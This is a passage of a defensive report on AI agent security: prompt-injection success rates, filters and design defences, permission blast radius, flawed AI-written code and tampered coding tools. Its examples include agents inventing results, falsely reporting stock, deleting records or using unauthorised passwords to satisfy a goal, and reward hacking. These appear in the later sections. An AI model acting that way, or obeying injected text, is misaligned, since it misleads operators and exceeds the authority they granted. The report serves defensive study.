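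If $p$ is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a better model cuts $p$ to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, but emails cost almost nothing to send. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, accordingly identifies persistence and scale as the main threat of indirect injection, rather than the success of a single attempt. Here $k$ counts only hostile items, not the honest emails an agent also reads.

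Attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, it overestimates the risk. A single-attempt rate of 4.7% implies 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has beaten only 43% of them, because half can't be beaten at all.

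An attacker who learns does better than the formula predicts. The swarm beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. At a constant success rate per attempt, it would have reached about 26% by attempt 320. It kept improving as the easier scenarios dropped out, the opposite of what happened with Opus 4.5.

Attack attempts are least independent after the first success. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to find a working message can then reuse it with a close to even chance of success, and can often use it against other models too. The few attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One family of near-identical messages worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.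 If fifty utilities use the same agent, an attack that works against one may well work against others.

An operator can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The water company could suspend its agent after three refused orders in a day. This works less well if the attacker can test the attack on his own copy of the product and send only the version that works.

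### Training and filters

Many defences try to lower $p$. Developers train the model on examples of attacks. According to SecurityBrief, Google DeepMind did this in 2025 by generating injections automatically and teaching Gemini to carry on with the user's request. Companies that build agents add instructions, markers and filters. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two defences Microsoft uses, a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart and a filter called Prompt Shields.

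Even a short instruction can help a lot against a simple attack. Reflection AI added a few lines telling the agent that tool results are data and that only the user's request counts. The success rate of its fixed attack message fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Without any attack, the share of tasks the models completed changed by between −5.2 and +6.6 percentage points. Much of that may be noise, since a single task accounted for up to 1.7 points. The instruction is easy to add and did little visible harm to performance, but Reflection AI didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it and wrote a message to get past it.

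Filters have also done well on known attacks. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a program that classifies incoming text with one that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. VentureBeat reports that it cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacks anyone can study in advance.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each of a set of web-browsing environments. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its newer ones. By July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios within Anthropic's own software, though the true success rate could still be around 2%.

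These are large gains, and a company that runs agents on an old model without filters is taking a risk it could easily reduce. But none of these defences guarantees that the next hostile message will fail. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an order in endless ways. In a small experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, an attacker targeting Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside filters on still succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 attempts at each.

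Filters also discard legitimate content. Google says that when Gemini in Gmail suspects an attack, it warns the user and leaves out the suspicious material, and sometimes uses none of the user's content. That is sensible for summarizing an inbox, but at a water company it would let an attacker hide a genuine fault report by adding a crude injection to the same email thread. A pump could then go unrepaired even though the agent ignored the injected instructions.

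### Designs that limit what hostile text can change

Other defences use ordinary software to limit what can happen when the model follows instructions in hostile text. David C considers these safeguards more important than trying to keep malicious content away from the model. He cites a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier can't place orders on the water company's behalf, so an agent that has read a supplier's email shouldn't be able to either.

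CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first sees the planner's request but no outside text, and writes a short program that searches the mailbox for quotations, extracts the price and delivery date from each, picks the cheapest that arrives by Friday, and drafts an order. The second reads the quotations and fills in the prices and dates, but can't use tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies fixed rules before each action. One rule might be that a delivery address taken from an email can't go into an order.

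This is close to a parameterised query. The program is the command and the quotation can only fill in its blanks, so an attacker can't add a step by rewording the quotation, however persuasive the new text is.

A later set of design patterns by some of the same researchers offers simpler arrangements for less complex jobs. The table compares three basic restrictions, with the water company's agent as the example.

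| Restriction | What a hostile quotation can't do | What it can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes its plan before reading | Add an order to a job that involved none | Give a false price or delivery date | Repairs whose next step depends on what a document says |
| A model without tools does the reading | Call any tool directly | Return a misleading summary | Some speed, since two models do the work of one |
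| Privileges drop to those of the text's author | Use access that the supplier lacks | Anything the supplier could do anyway | Orders placed without a person after reading outside mail |

A fixed plan leaves a serious gap because it does not stop an agent from using false values. If a supplier's document gives the wrong pressure rating for a valve, the agent will put the wrong number into the order. The company has to check such values against another source. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in the technical documents that a model uses to fill in compliance records. Against GPT-4o, attacks that falsified the record succeeded every time, while attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded in 30% of trials. Against the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the average success rate was 10.7%. Falsification probably accounts for most of that average, because four other kinds of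 attack, including overrides and data theft, succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time.

The rules can also be wrong. Someone has to decide which values may go into which actions, and if they forget to restrict the delivery address, hostile content can still change it. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES similarly tracks the flow of information through an agent in order to block injections deterministically. Conseca, another proposal from 2025, has a language model write the rules for each task, which saves labour but makes the protection depend on how good the model's rules are. None of these designs helps much if the hostile text is in a tool's description, because the model that writes the plan has to read the descriptions first.

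Fixing an agent's plan in advance prevents it from completing some tasks, and how many depends on the work. The agent can still handle a routine inspection without difficulty. Fault-finding is harder, because a remark in the log about a noisy gearbox should lead the agent to look up the gearbox, and a plan written before reading the log may have no step for that. An operator can estimate the loss from its own records. If 30 of its last 200 repairs changed course because of something found only in the log, it should expect the agent to hand roughly 15% of its jobs back to a planner.

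Testing these designs against determined attackers matters more than testing bare models again. Kurakin and colleagues mention CaMeL and FIDES, but their swarm attacked Gemini without either, so its 34% result is not evidence against them. An attacker facing CaMeL would look for a value worth falsifying or a missing rule, and a useful test would reward finding either.

Training and filters are still useful in such a design because they make the reading model less likely to return a false price. Kurakin and colleagues recommend layers of defence for this reason, and Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's control flow. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. The water company can tolerate an occasional bad quotation if a planner sees every order above $500, but it couldn't tolerate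 an occasional failure in an agent that reads email and also sets the chlorine dose.

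## How an agent's permissions and connections spread the damage

A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow and what other systems will accept from it. If the same hostile email takes over the same agent at two companies, one may lose an afternoon's work while the other loses its contract files, depending on the permissions and connections each company had already given the agent.

### A procurement agent, step by step

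The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate how damage spreads with a fictional organisation whose agent approves purchases and corresponds with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files at launch, and doesn't review that access later. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, which the attacker uses to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's, which delays detection.

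The agencies don't explain how an attacker who controls the tool gains control of the agent, but two routes are likely. The tool's replies enter the model's context, so the attacker can add a prompt injection to them. The agent may also send the tool a password or key, which the attacker can copy.

| Step | Missing control | What the control would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access at launch | Least privilege, with regular reviews | The agent could have drafted payments but not approved them |
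| Other agents trust its output | An independent check before they act on it | A false approval would have gone no further |
| The attacker compromises a tool | Vetted tools, fixed to approved versions and kept away from the agent's keys | The compromise would have been less likely, with no key to copy |
| The attacker approves payments | A policy check on every payment | The payment system would have refused a payment that matched no genuine order |
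| The logs look legitimate | Logs that record who or what prompted each action, and staff who review them | Staff would have noticed sooner, though probably after the first payment |

Least privilege would have helped the most here, because it works even if the company never discovers the attack. Vetting tools is worthwhile, but a company with dozens of them will probably miss a bad one eventually. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out approving payments.

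### Permissions that are too broad or out of date

Organisations often grant an agent more access than it needs because working out the exact permissions takes time. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Connecting an agent with an API key, as many developers do, can make this worse. An API key is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, explains that these keys give broad access to a service and can't set finer limits on what the agent does there.

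Unneeded access is riskier when an agent has it than when an employee does. If a clerk has access to payroll records but no reason to open them, the clerk will probably never try. An agent with a loosely worded goal may quickly try many ways to achieve it, and NIST warns that it may use tools or data nobody expected it to use.

A permission that was appropriate when the company granted it can also be wrong by the time the agent uses it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The software checks permissions at start-up and stores the results. After an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent still relies on those stored results, so it can call account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds,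 because little separates them from the support agent.

Even a new check can fail if it covers only the agent's rights. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. To prevent this, the software would also have to check whether the insider has permission to delete them.

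### Shared keys and false identities

An API key works for anyone who holds it, and so does a bearer token, a temporary pass that a service issues after a login. NIST warns that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. If five agents share a key, a leak from any one of them exposes everything the key opens, and the company can't cancel the key without stopping all five. If the key is valid for a year, a thief may have months to use it.

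Someone who steals an agent's key can pose as the agent. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour may not flag the thief, because it has learned to treat that agent's activity as normal.

Agents can also act under a person's identity. According to NIST, individuals commonly give agents their own personal or work credentials, and running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account has much the same effect. The agent then has all of the employee's access, and it is harder to tell whether the employee or the agent acted. This is a particular problem in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a payment or opened a record.

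### Errors passed from agent to agent

Agents can also spread damage by trusting one another's output. The agencies describe a group of agents that plan work, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes them replan and pass vague subtasks back and forth until computing resources run short. When some steps fail, agents fill the gaps with invented results, which the next agents accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends back harmful instructions, compromises another agent and exposes sensitive documents. The agencies attribute the outcome to how the parts interact, not to a single bug.

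A milder case could easily occur at the water company. Suppose a stock agent's database lookup fails, but the agent reports that a bearing is in stock. The scheduling agent books a crew and the purchasing agent cancels the order for a new bearing, both sensible responses to the report. The crew arrives and finds no bearing, and the company must wait six weeks for a replacement that would have come that week.

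Ordinary software could prevent this by passing along the database's reply with the agent's summary and refusing to book a crew without that reply. The agencies recommend a similar default, in which an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a person. They also suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, though this helps less if all the agents run on the same model.

### Counting what an attacker can reach

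An operator can work out a component's blast radius by drawing a graph. Each agent, tool and data store is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another if someone who controls the first could change the second or influence what it does. The blast radius of a compromised tool $t$ is the set of points that a path of arrows connects to it:

$$R(t)=\{v \neq t : \text{a path of arrows leads from } t \text{ to } v\}$$

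Suppose the water company now has three agents, and an attacker compromises the price-comparison tool that the purchasing agent uses. The layout is invented.

| Component | What it can change or influence |
|---|---|
| Price-comparison tool | Purchasing agent |
| Purchasing agent | Supplier mailbox, contract files, payment system, payments agent, scheduling agent |
| Payments agent | Payment system, ledger, suppliers' bank details |
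| Scheduling agent | Work orders, stock records, crew rota |

From the tool, the attacker can reach 11 components: the purchasing agent, then the five items in that agent's row, then five more systems through the other two agents. The tool itself has no access to company data, so reviewers who looked at each component separately would probably rate it harmless.

The company considers two changes. It could narrow the purchasing agent's permissions by removing its write access to the contract files and the payment system. It could also cut the trust link between the purchasing agent and the payments agent, so that the payments agent pays only when warehouse staff have entered a delivery receipt.

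| Change | Agents reachable | Systems reachable | Total | Can the attacker reach the payment system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 11 | Yes, by two routes |
| Permissions narrowed | 3 | 7 | 10 | Yes, through the payments agent |
| Trust link cut | 2 | 6 | 8 | Yes, directly |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |

Narrowing the permissions protects one item and cutting the link protects three, but doing both protects five. The fifth is the payment system, which either route leaves exposed. A company that only narrowed the permissions could truthfully say that its purchasing agent has no access to payments, but an attacker could still use that agent to get a payment made.

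The choice of warehouse receipts matters too. If the payments agent confirmed deliveries from the stock records instead, the attacker could change those records through the scheduling agent. That would restore the link indirectly, in a way that wouldn't appear in any list of permissions, because the payments agent would only be reading the records.

A simple count gives the crew rota the same weight as the payment system, so it may be more useful to identify the few systems whose loss would harm the company most and look for every route to them. The count also reflects the worst case, because an arrow means only that an attacker might get across. Suppose he has a 30% chance of taking over the purchasing agent and, independently, a 30% chance of using it to deceive the payments agent. His chance of reaching the payment system by this route is 9%. If the purchasing agent had direct access to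 the payment system, his chance would be 30%.

The graph is only as accurate as the company's list of agents, which can miss agents that other agents create while they work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents that staff regularly compare with the agents running. Any agent or key that isn't in the registry would get no access.

### Controls that shorten the attacker's reach

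The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, which lets the company revoke one agent's access without disturbing the rest. They also want both sides of every connection to prove who they are. These controls stop impostors and help investigators, but they don't stop a confused deputy, which is a legitimate agent tricked into misusing its permissions. A purchasing agent that follows a hostile instruction still has its genuine key, so it will pass every identity check.

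Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, because a token that expires when the job ends is useless to someone who finds it in a log a week later. NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key held by its rightful user, so a copied token won't work without the key. Neither measure stops an attacker who is still influencing the agent, because the agent will keep requesting new tokens and using them on the attacker's behalf.

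Checking every call against a policy deals with that attacker more directly. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, which is software outside the agent that approves or refuses each request. A conventional token might simply let the agent use the payment system. NIST describes a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much narrower permissions, so a token could cover one payment to one supplier for up to $500. The attacker could then misuse only that payment. Someone has to write these rules, though, and staff will soon ask for an exception if a rule refuses too many genuine orders.

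The check becomes harder when agents delegate. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from Permit.io, which sells access-control software, describes a chain in which agent A calls agent B, which calls service C. The service often receives only B's credential, not the original user's request or limits. If a planner who may spend $500 asks a scheduling agent for a part, and that agent asks a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit, the payment system may apply the $20,000 limit. Proposed transaction tokens would carry the original limits along the chain, so that authority could shrink at each step but not grow.

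Segmentation puts agents in separate parts of the network, so an attacker who controls the support agent can't connect to the billing agent. It still works if someone has set a permission wrongly. But it has to leave open the connections that the business needs, and attackers will use those if they can.

To keep an agent from altering the record of its own actions, the agencies recommend that it have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. The payment system can also keep its own record of what it received, which the company can compare with the agent's account. Even a tamper-proof log can show nothing wrong if it records only that a trusted agent approved a payment, as happened in the procurement scenario. The log should also record the request and the tool reply that came before the approval. Such logs grow large and repetitive, so the company needs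 software to search them and people to read the results.

### The state of NIST's guidance

Much of the official work on these controls is taking place at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The candidates include OAuth, which issues limited tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own cryptographic identities. The paper also sought public comment on how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how to handle delegation, and how to make logs tamper-proof.

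*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that they received more than 600 formal responses. In his summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November, Galluzzo still called the demonstration project "planned". In late October, NIST published ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that these would make every agent traceable to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. A practice guide with detailed examples is due at the end of the project.

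NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". At that point it offered a draft outline only for predictive AI, so utilities had no NIST checklist for their agents.

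NIST gives impressions rather than figures for how many organisations already apply these controls, based on public comments and discussions with industry. It describes zero-trust systems, which verify every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network, as increasingly common. Granting access only when it is needed is less widespread. This suggests that many agents run without the full set of controls, but we can't tell from it whether a typical utility has most of them or almost none.

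### Is zero trust enough?

Some practitioners think organisations mainly need to apply the security controls they already have. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article, argues that American federal agencies already have much of the framework through their zero-trust programmes, because they have spent years strengthening identity checks and reducing standing access. The cloud provider AWS maintains that all the traditional controls still apply, and that least privilege matters at least as much for agents as for older systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes NIST's existing controls as a common technical foundation for managing risks to AI systems.

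Gekker and colleagues are less confident. They write that traditional security measures "may no longer suffice" for agents, and the experts they consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority in AI security. One co-author helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, so he stands to gain if readers agree. AWS has the opposite interest because it sells many of the traditional controls.

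The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need fine-grained answers from access-management systems whose use is still maturing. A reader commenting on NIST's August post raised a more basic objection, that permissions determine what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is true of both agents and employees. A company limits what a dishonest clerk can steal by capping the clerk's spending and comparing invoices with deliveries, and both measures work on an agent.

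The procurement scenario supports the first camp. All the controls in the table above exist today, and the fictional organisation failed because it didn't use them. A water company whose agents all work on its own systems has little reason to wait for a new standard before narrowing their permissions.

The case for new standards is stronger when agents delegate through several steps, and strongest when the agents belong to different organisations. If the water company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the company can't inspect the supplier's registry, keys or policy rules. A commenter from Hushmesh argues under the same NIST post that these hidden dependencies accumulate as agents connect, and that existing identity systems can't verify them. Hushmesh is developing an alternative to those systems. Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources out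 of their initial project. For now, the company can treat a message from the supplier's agent as cautiously as an email from the supplier.

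## Vulnerabilities in software written with AI

A water company that runs no AI agents can still receive software with AI-made flaws from its suppliers. The supplier of its billing portal may use a coding agent, which writes and edits programs, and the author of a free component inside the portal may use one too. The company may not know about these flaws.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Programmers usually check new code with functional tests, which confirm that it does what the user asked. A security test attacks the program and checks that the attack fails. Suppose a portal lets contractors upload zipped inspection reports. Code that unpacks every normal file correctly will pass its functional tests, even if a specially made file could overwrite other data on the server.

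Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents leave such flaws in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents write it again as a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. This produced 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests graded a single attempt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, with older models and 186 feature requests for Python projects.

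| Study | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | not tested |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| | Kimi K3 | about 90% | 16.4% | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | not tested |

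A one-sentence reminder to write code that is secure as well as functional nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and barely changed how often the code worked, so there is little reason to leave it out. But even with the reminder, more than half of the tasks ended in code that was insecure or didn't work.

The agents did best on memory safety, which mostly requires local checks, such as whether data fits the space reserved for it. They wrote working, secure code in 34% of those attempts, but in under 1% of attempts where the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. An agent can't tell from the code which customers may see which records, so the water company has to put that rule in its instructions to the supplier.

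Agents can also copy flaws. Security experts who examined failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 145 tasks, coding agents looked at the project's existing safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. A single insecure example in the surrounding code raised the share of working but exploitable results by 6.3 percentage points, even when the safeguard was also in view. This is a concern for utilities, whose software may still follow coding practices that are decades old.

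### Comparison with human programmers

These benchmarks can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. Most of the tasks come from published vulnerabilities, so human programmers had already written insecure code for them. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases. Their 25% success rate therefore applies to tasks where a vulnerability is easy to introduce, unlike most everyday programming tasks. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 public files credited to AI tools and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them.

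Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran automatic scanners on 787,562 human-written functions and on versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of those functions. The AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, which is common in industrial controllers, the human versions had more high-severity findings. The AI functions were about half as long, which may explain part of their advantage in C but makes their Python and Java results look worse, since they had more findings in less code.

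Agents did better than people in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which scanned pull requests, or proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. Suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. The rate was 9.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but its pull requests were also much larger. The scanner matches text patterns, so it can't detect a missing access check. The data end in July 2025.

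The evidence shows that whether code works is a poor indicator of whether it is secure, whoever wrote it. It doesn't support a general claim that AI code is more dangerous than human code.

### Invented packages and tampered tools

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made components that they download by name from public registries. A language model produces package names by predicting likely text, so it sometimes gives a plausible name for a package that does not exist. Improta and colleagues mention invented libraries as an error that human reviewers are not trained to expect.

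If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and little harm is done. But an attacker who learns that models tend to invent a certain name can register it and publish malicious code under it. The next developer who follows the model's suggestion will install that code, and so will an agent that installs packages without asking. A company can prevent this by allowing only packages that someone has checked.

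Attackers can also supply the name of a malicious package themselves. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file, found in a Downloads folder, that contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install one.

Attackers can compromise the coding tool itself. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the extension that adds Anthropic's Claude Code agent to a code editor was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by the editor company Cursor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension tried to give the attacker permanent login access to the developer's computer. The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of stored settings that looked like passwords or keys. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected and that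 the login usually wouldn't work, because enabling it required administrator rights that the extension lacked on most machines.

Phorion, a Mac security company, discovered the attack. It first noticed suspicious activity on users' computers, according to the Russian-language report *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026). Cursor stopped distributing the extension, then shut down and rebuilt the whole marketplace, according to The News' *Malicious Claude Code extension hit Cursor*. A new version replaced the malicious one, but updating didn't remove a back door the old version had already installed, so affected developers had to search their machines for it.

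The News advised users to check the extension's publisher, but according to the Russian report, the malicious copy appeared under Anthropic's verified account, so this check would not have exposed it. Such attacks are a particular concern for infrastructure suppliers because a developer's computer may hold the keys for publishing updates to every customer.

### More code than people can review

Human review is supposed to catch the flaws that tests miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how human review changed at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

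The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to a company that started with 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
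| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code in total than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew ninefold. AI reviewers covered part of this gap, as the share of pull requests they examined rose from 19% to about 84%.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Bug fixes soon after a merge didn't become more common either. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, developers revert a change after noticing a problem, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. The study didn't count vulnerabilities or security incidents, and it didn't test whether the AI reviewers catch the flaws that people used to catch.

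More code can also mean more flaws, even if each change is safer. As a rough illustration, if a team replaced 100 human pull requests with 209 from agents, matching the increase per developer at this company, the number containing a suspicious pattern would rise from 4.6 to 6.1 at Kraishan's rates.

Human review is also limited in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in AI-related projects, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few heavy users may account for it. Among contributors running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. An infrastructure supplier that uses packages from such projects relies on whatever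 review those projects carried out.

The water company could limit how much code may wait for review and reserve human reviewers for changes to logins, payments and anything that connects to the plant. It would then merge less code than its agents can write.

### Checks before and after merging

A supplier can require code to pass security tests before it is merged, which keeps code that fails them out of the product. The tests need to be good, however. Wu and colleagues found that many existing security tests inspected only the program's source code, and that a coding agent could sometimes pass them by adding a comment. With an AI agent's help, five experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. Someone other than the coding agent should also decide what to test. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests.

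Tests of the source code won't catch mistakes in packaging. *VibeGuard* (2026), which proposes a security gate for AI-written code, cites a release of Claude Code in March 2026 that accidentally included about 512,000 lines of the product's original source code. A final check should therefore examine the files that customers will receive.

The other controls deal with components from outside. An attack on Cline, another AI coding tool, shows how these controls work. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a false update, version 2.3.0 (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). It installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. OpenClaw was harmless in this case, but the same method could have delivered malware. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token, according to Miggo's advisory.

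A pinned dependency is a package fixed to one exact version, ideally with a digital fingerprint of its contents. A developer who had pinned the previous version of Cline wouldn't have received the false update. Waiting a few days before accepting any new version would have avoided both this attack and the one on Cursor's users, since each lasted less than half a day. But pinning and waiting also delay genuine security fixes. An exception for urgent fixes helps if someone confirms the fix is real, because an attacker can label a malicious version urgent.

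A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. Cline now publishes through an automated build service that creates these records. An attacker with only a stolen token couldn't produce a valid record, so customers could reject the attacker's package, but only if their software checks for one. Provenance doesn't show that code is safe, because the record will still be valid if a coding agent writes a flaw and the normal build system packages it.

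A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. It prevents nothing by itself, but when someone finds a flaw in a package, the water company can search its lists for that package instead of asking every supplier. The list normally covers what is in the product, so it would omit the tampered editor extension that a supplier's developer used while writing the software. Suppliers therefore need a separate inventory of their coding tools.

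### AI repairs and old equipment

AI can also remove flaws from code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes how GitHub's Copilot introduced a risk that outsiders could run commands in the networking program hysteria2, and how a later change made with Copilot's help removed it. Using several models may work better than using one. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of their six models produced a secure solution in 44% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. They suggest having a second model review the first one's code. But their experiment measured how securely each model writes code, and a model may be better or worse at finding another's mistakes.

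AI repairs can introduce new problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 such pull requests and found that 15.4% introduced at least one new warning. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, and fixing a serious flaw may be worth introducing a minor one. Still, AI repairs need the same tests as any other change.

Developing a fix faster helps only if the fix is installed. Gekker and colleagues point out that distribution, integration, staff capacity and cost can delay a fix or keep it from being adopted. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in days, for a billing portal and a pump controller. In both cases, AI cuts the time to find a flaw and write the fix from 40 days to 2.

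| | Find and fix | Test | Wait to install | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing portal | 40, or 2 with AI | 5 | 1 | 46 | 8 |
| Pump controller | 40, or 2 with AI | 40 | 90 | 170 | 132 |

AI cuts the delay by more than four fifths for the portal but by less than a quarter for the controller, where testing and waiting for an outage take most of the time. AI might also shorten the testing, but it can't shorten the wait for an outage.

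AI may also help less with the old code that such equipment runs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases and by 12% in those from before 2022, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance. Those were business programs, so the figure for controllers could be quite different.

If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a controller, the water company may lack the source code and test equipment to repair the software itself, even if it has a very capable AI model. The company can negotiate for these more easily before it buys the controller. The contract could require a bill of materials, set how many years the manufacturer must supply fixes, and give the company access to the source code if that support ends early.

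## When agents exceed their authority without an attacker

An AI agent can delete a company's records or break into another organisation's computers even if nobody has attacked it or tampered with its software. This happened several times in 2026 while agents were working on legitimately assigned tasks.

Suppose a planner at the water company tells the scheduling agent to "clear the overdue work orders". The planner wants crews to do the repairs, but the agent might misread the instruction and delete the orders. It might instead postpone every due date by a year, which clears the overdue list without getting any pumps repaired. Or it might find another department's password in a shared folder and use it to book that department's crews, even though nobody authorised it to do so.

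Filters for hostile text don't help here, because the only instruction came from the planner. Narrow permissions still do, since they can prevent an agent from deleting work orders by mistake.

### Shortcuts that satisfy the goal as stated

Specification gaming occurs when a system achieves a goal as stated but not as intended. A closely related term, reward hacking, refers to a model earning a high score without doing the task in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

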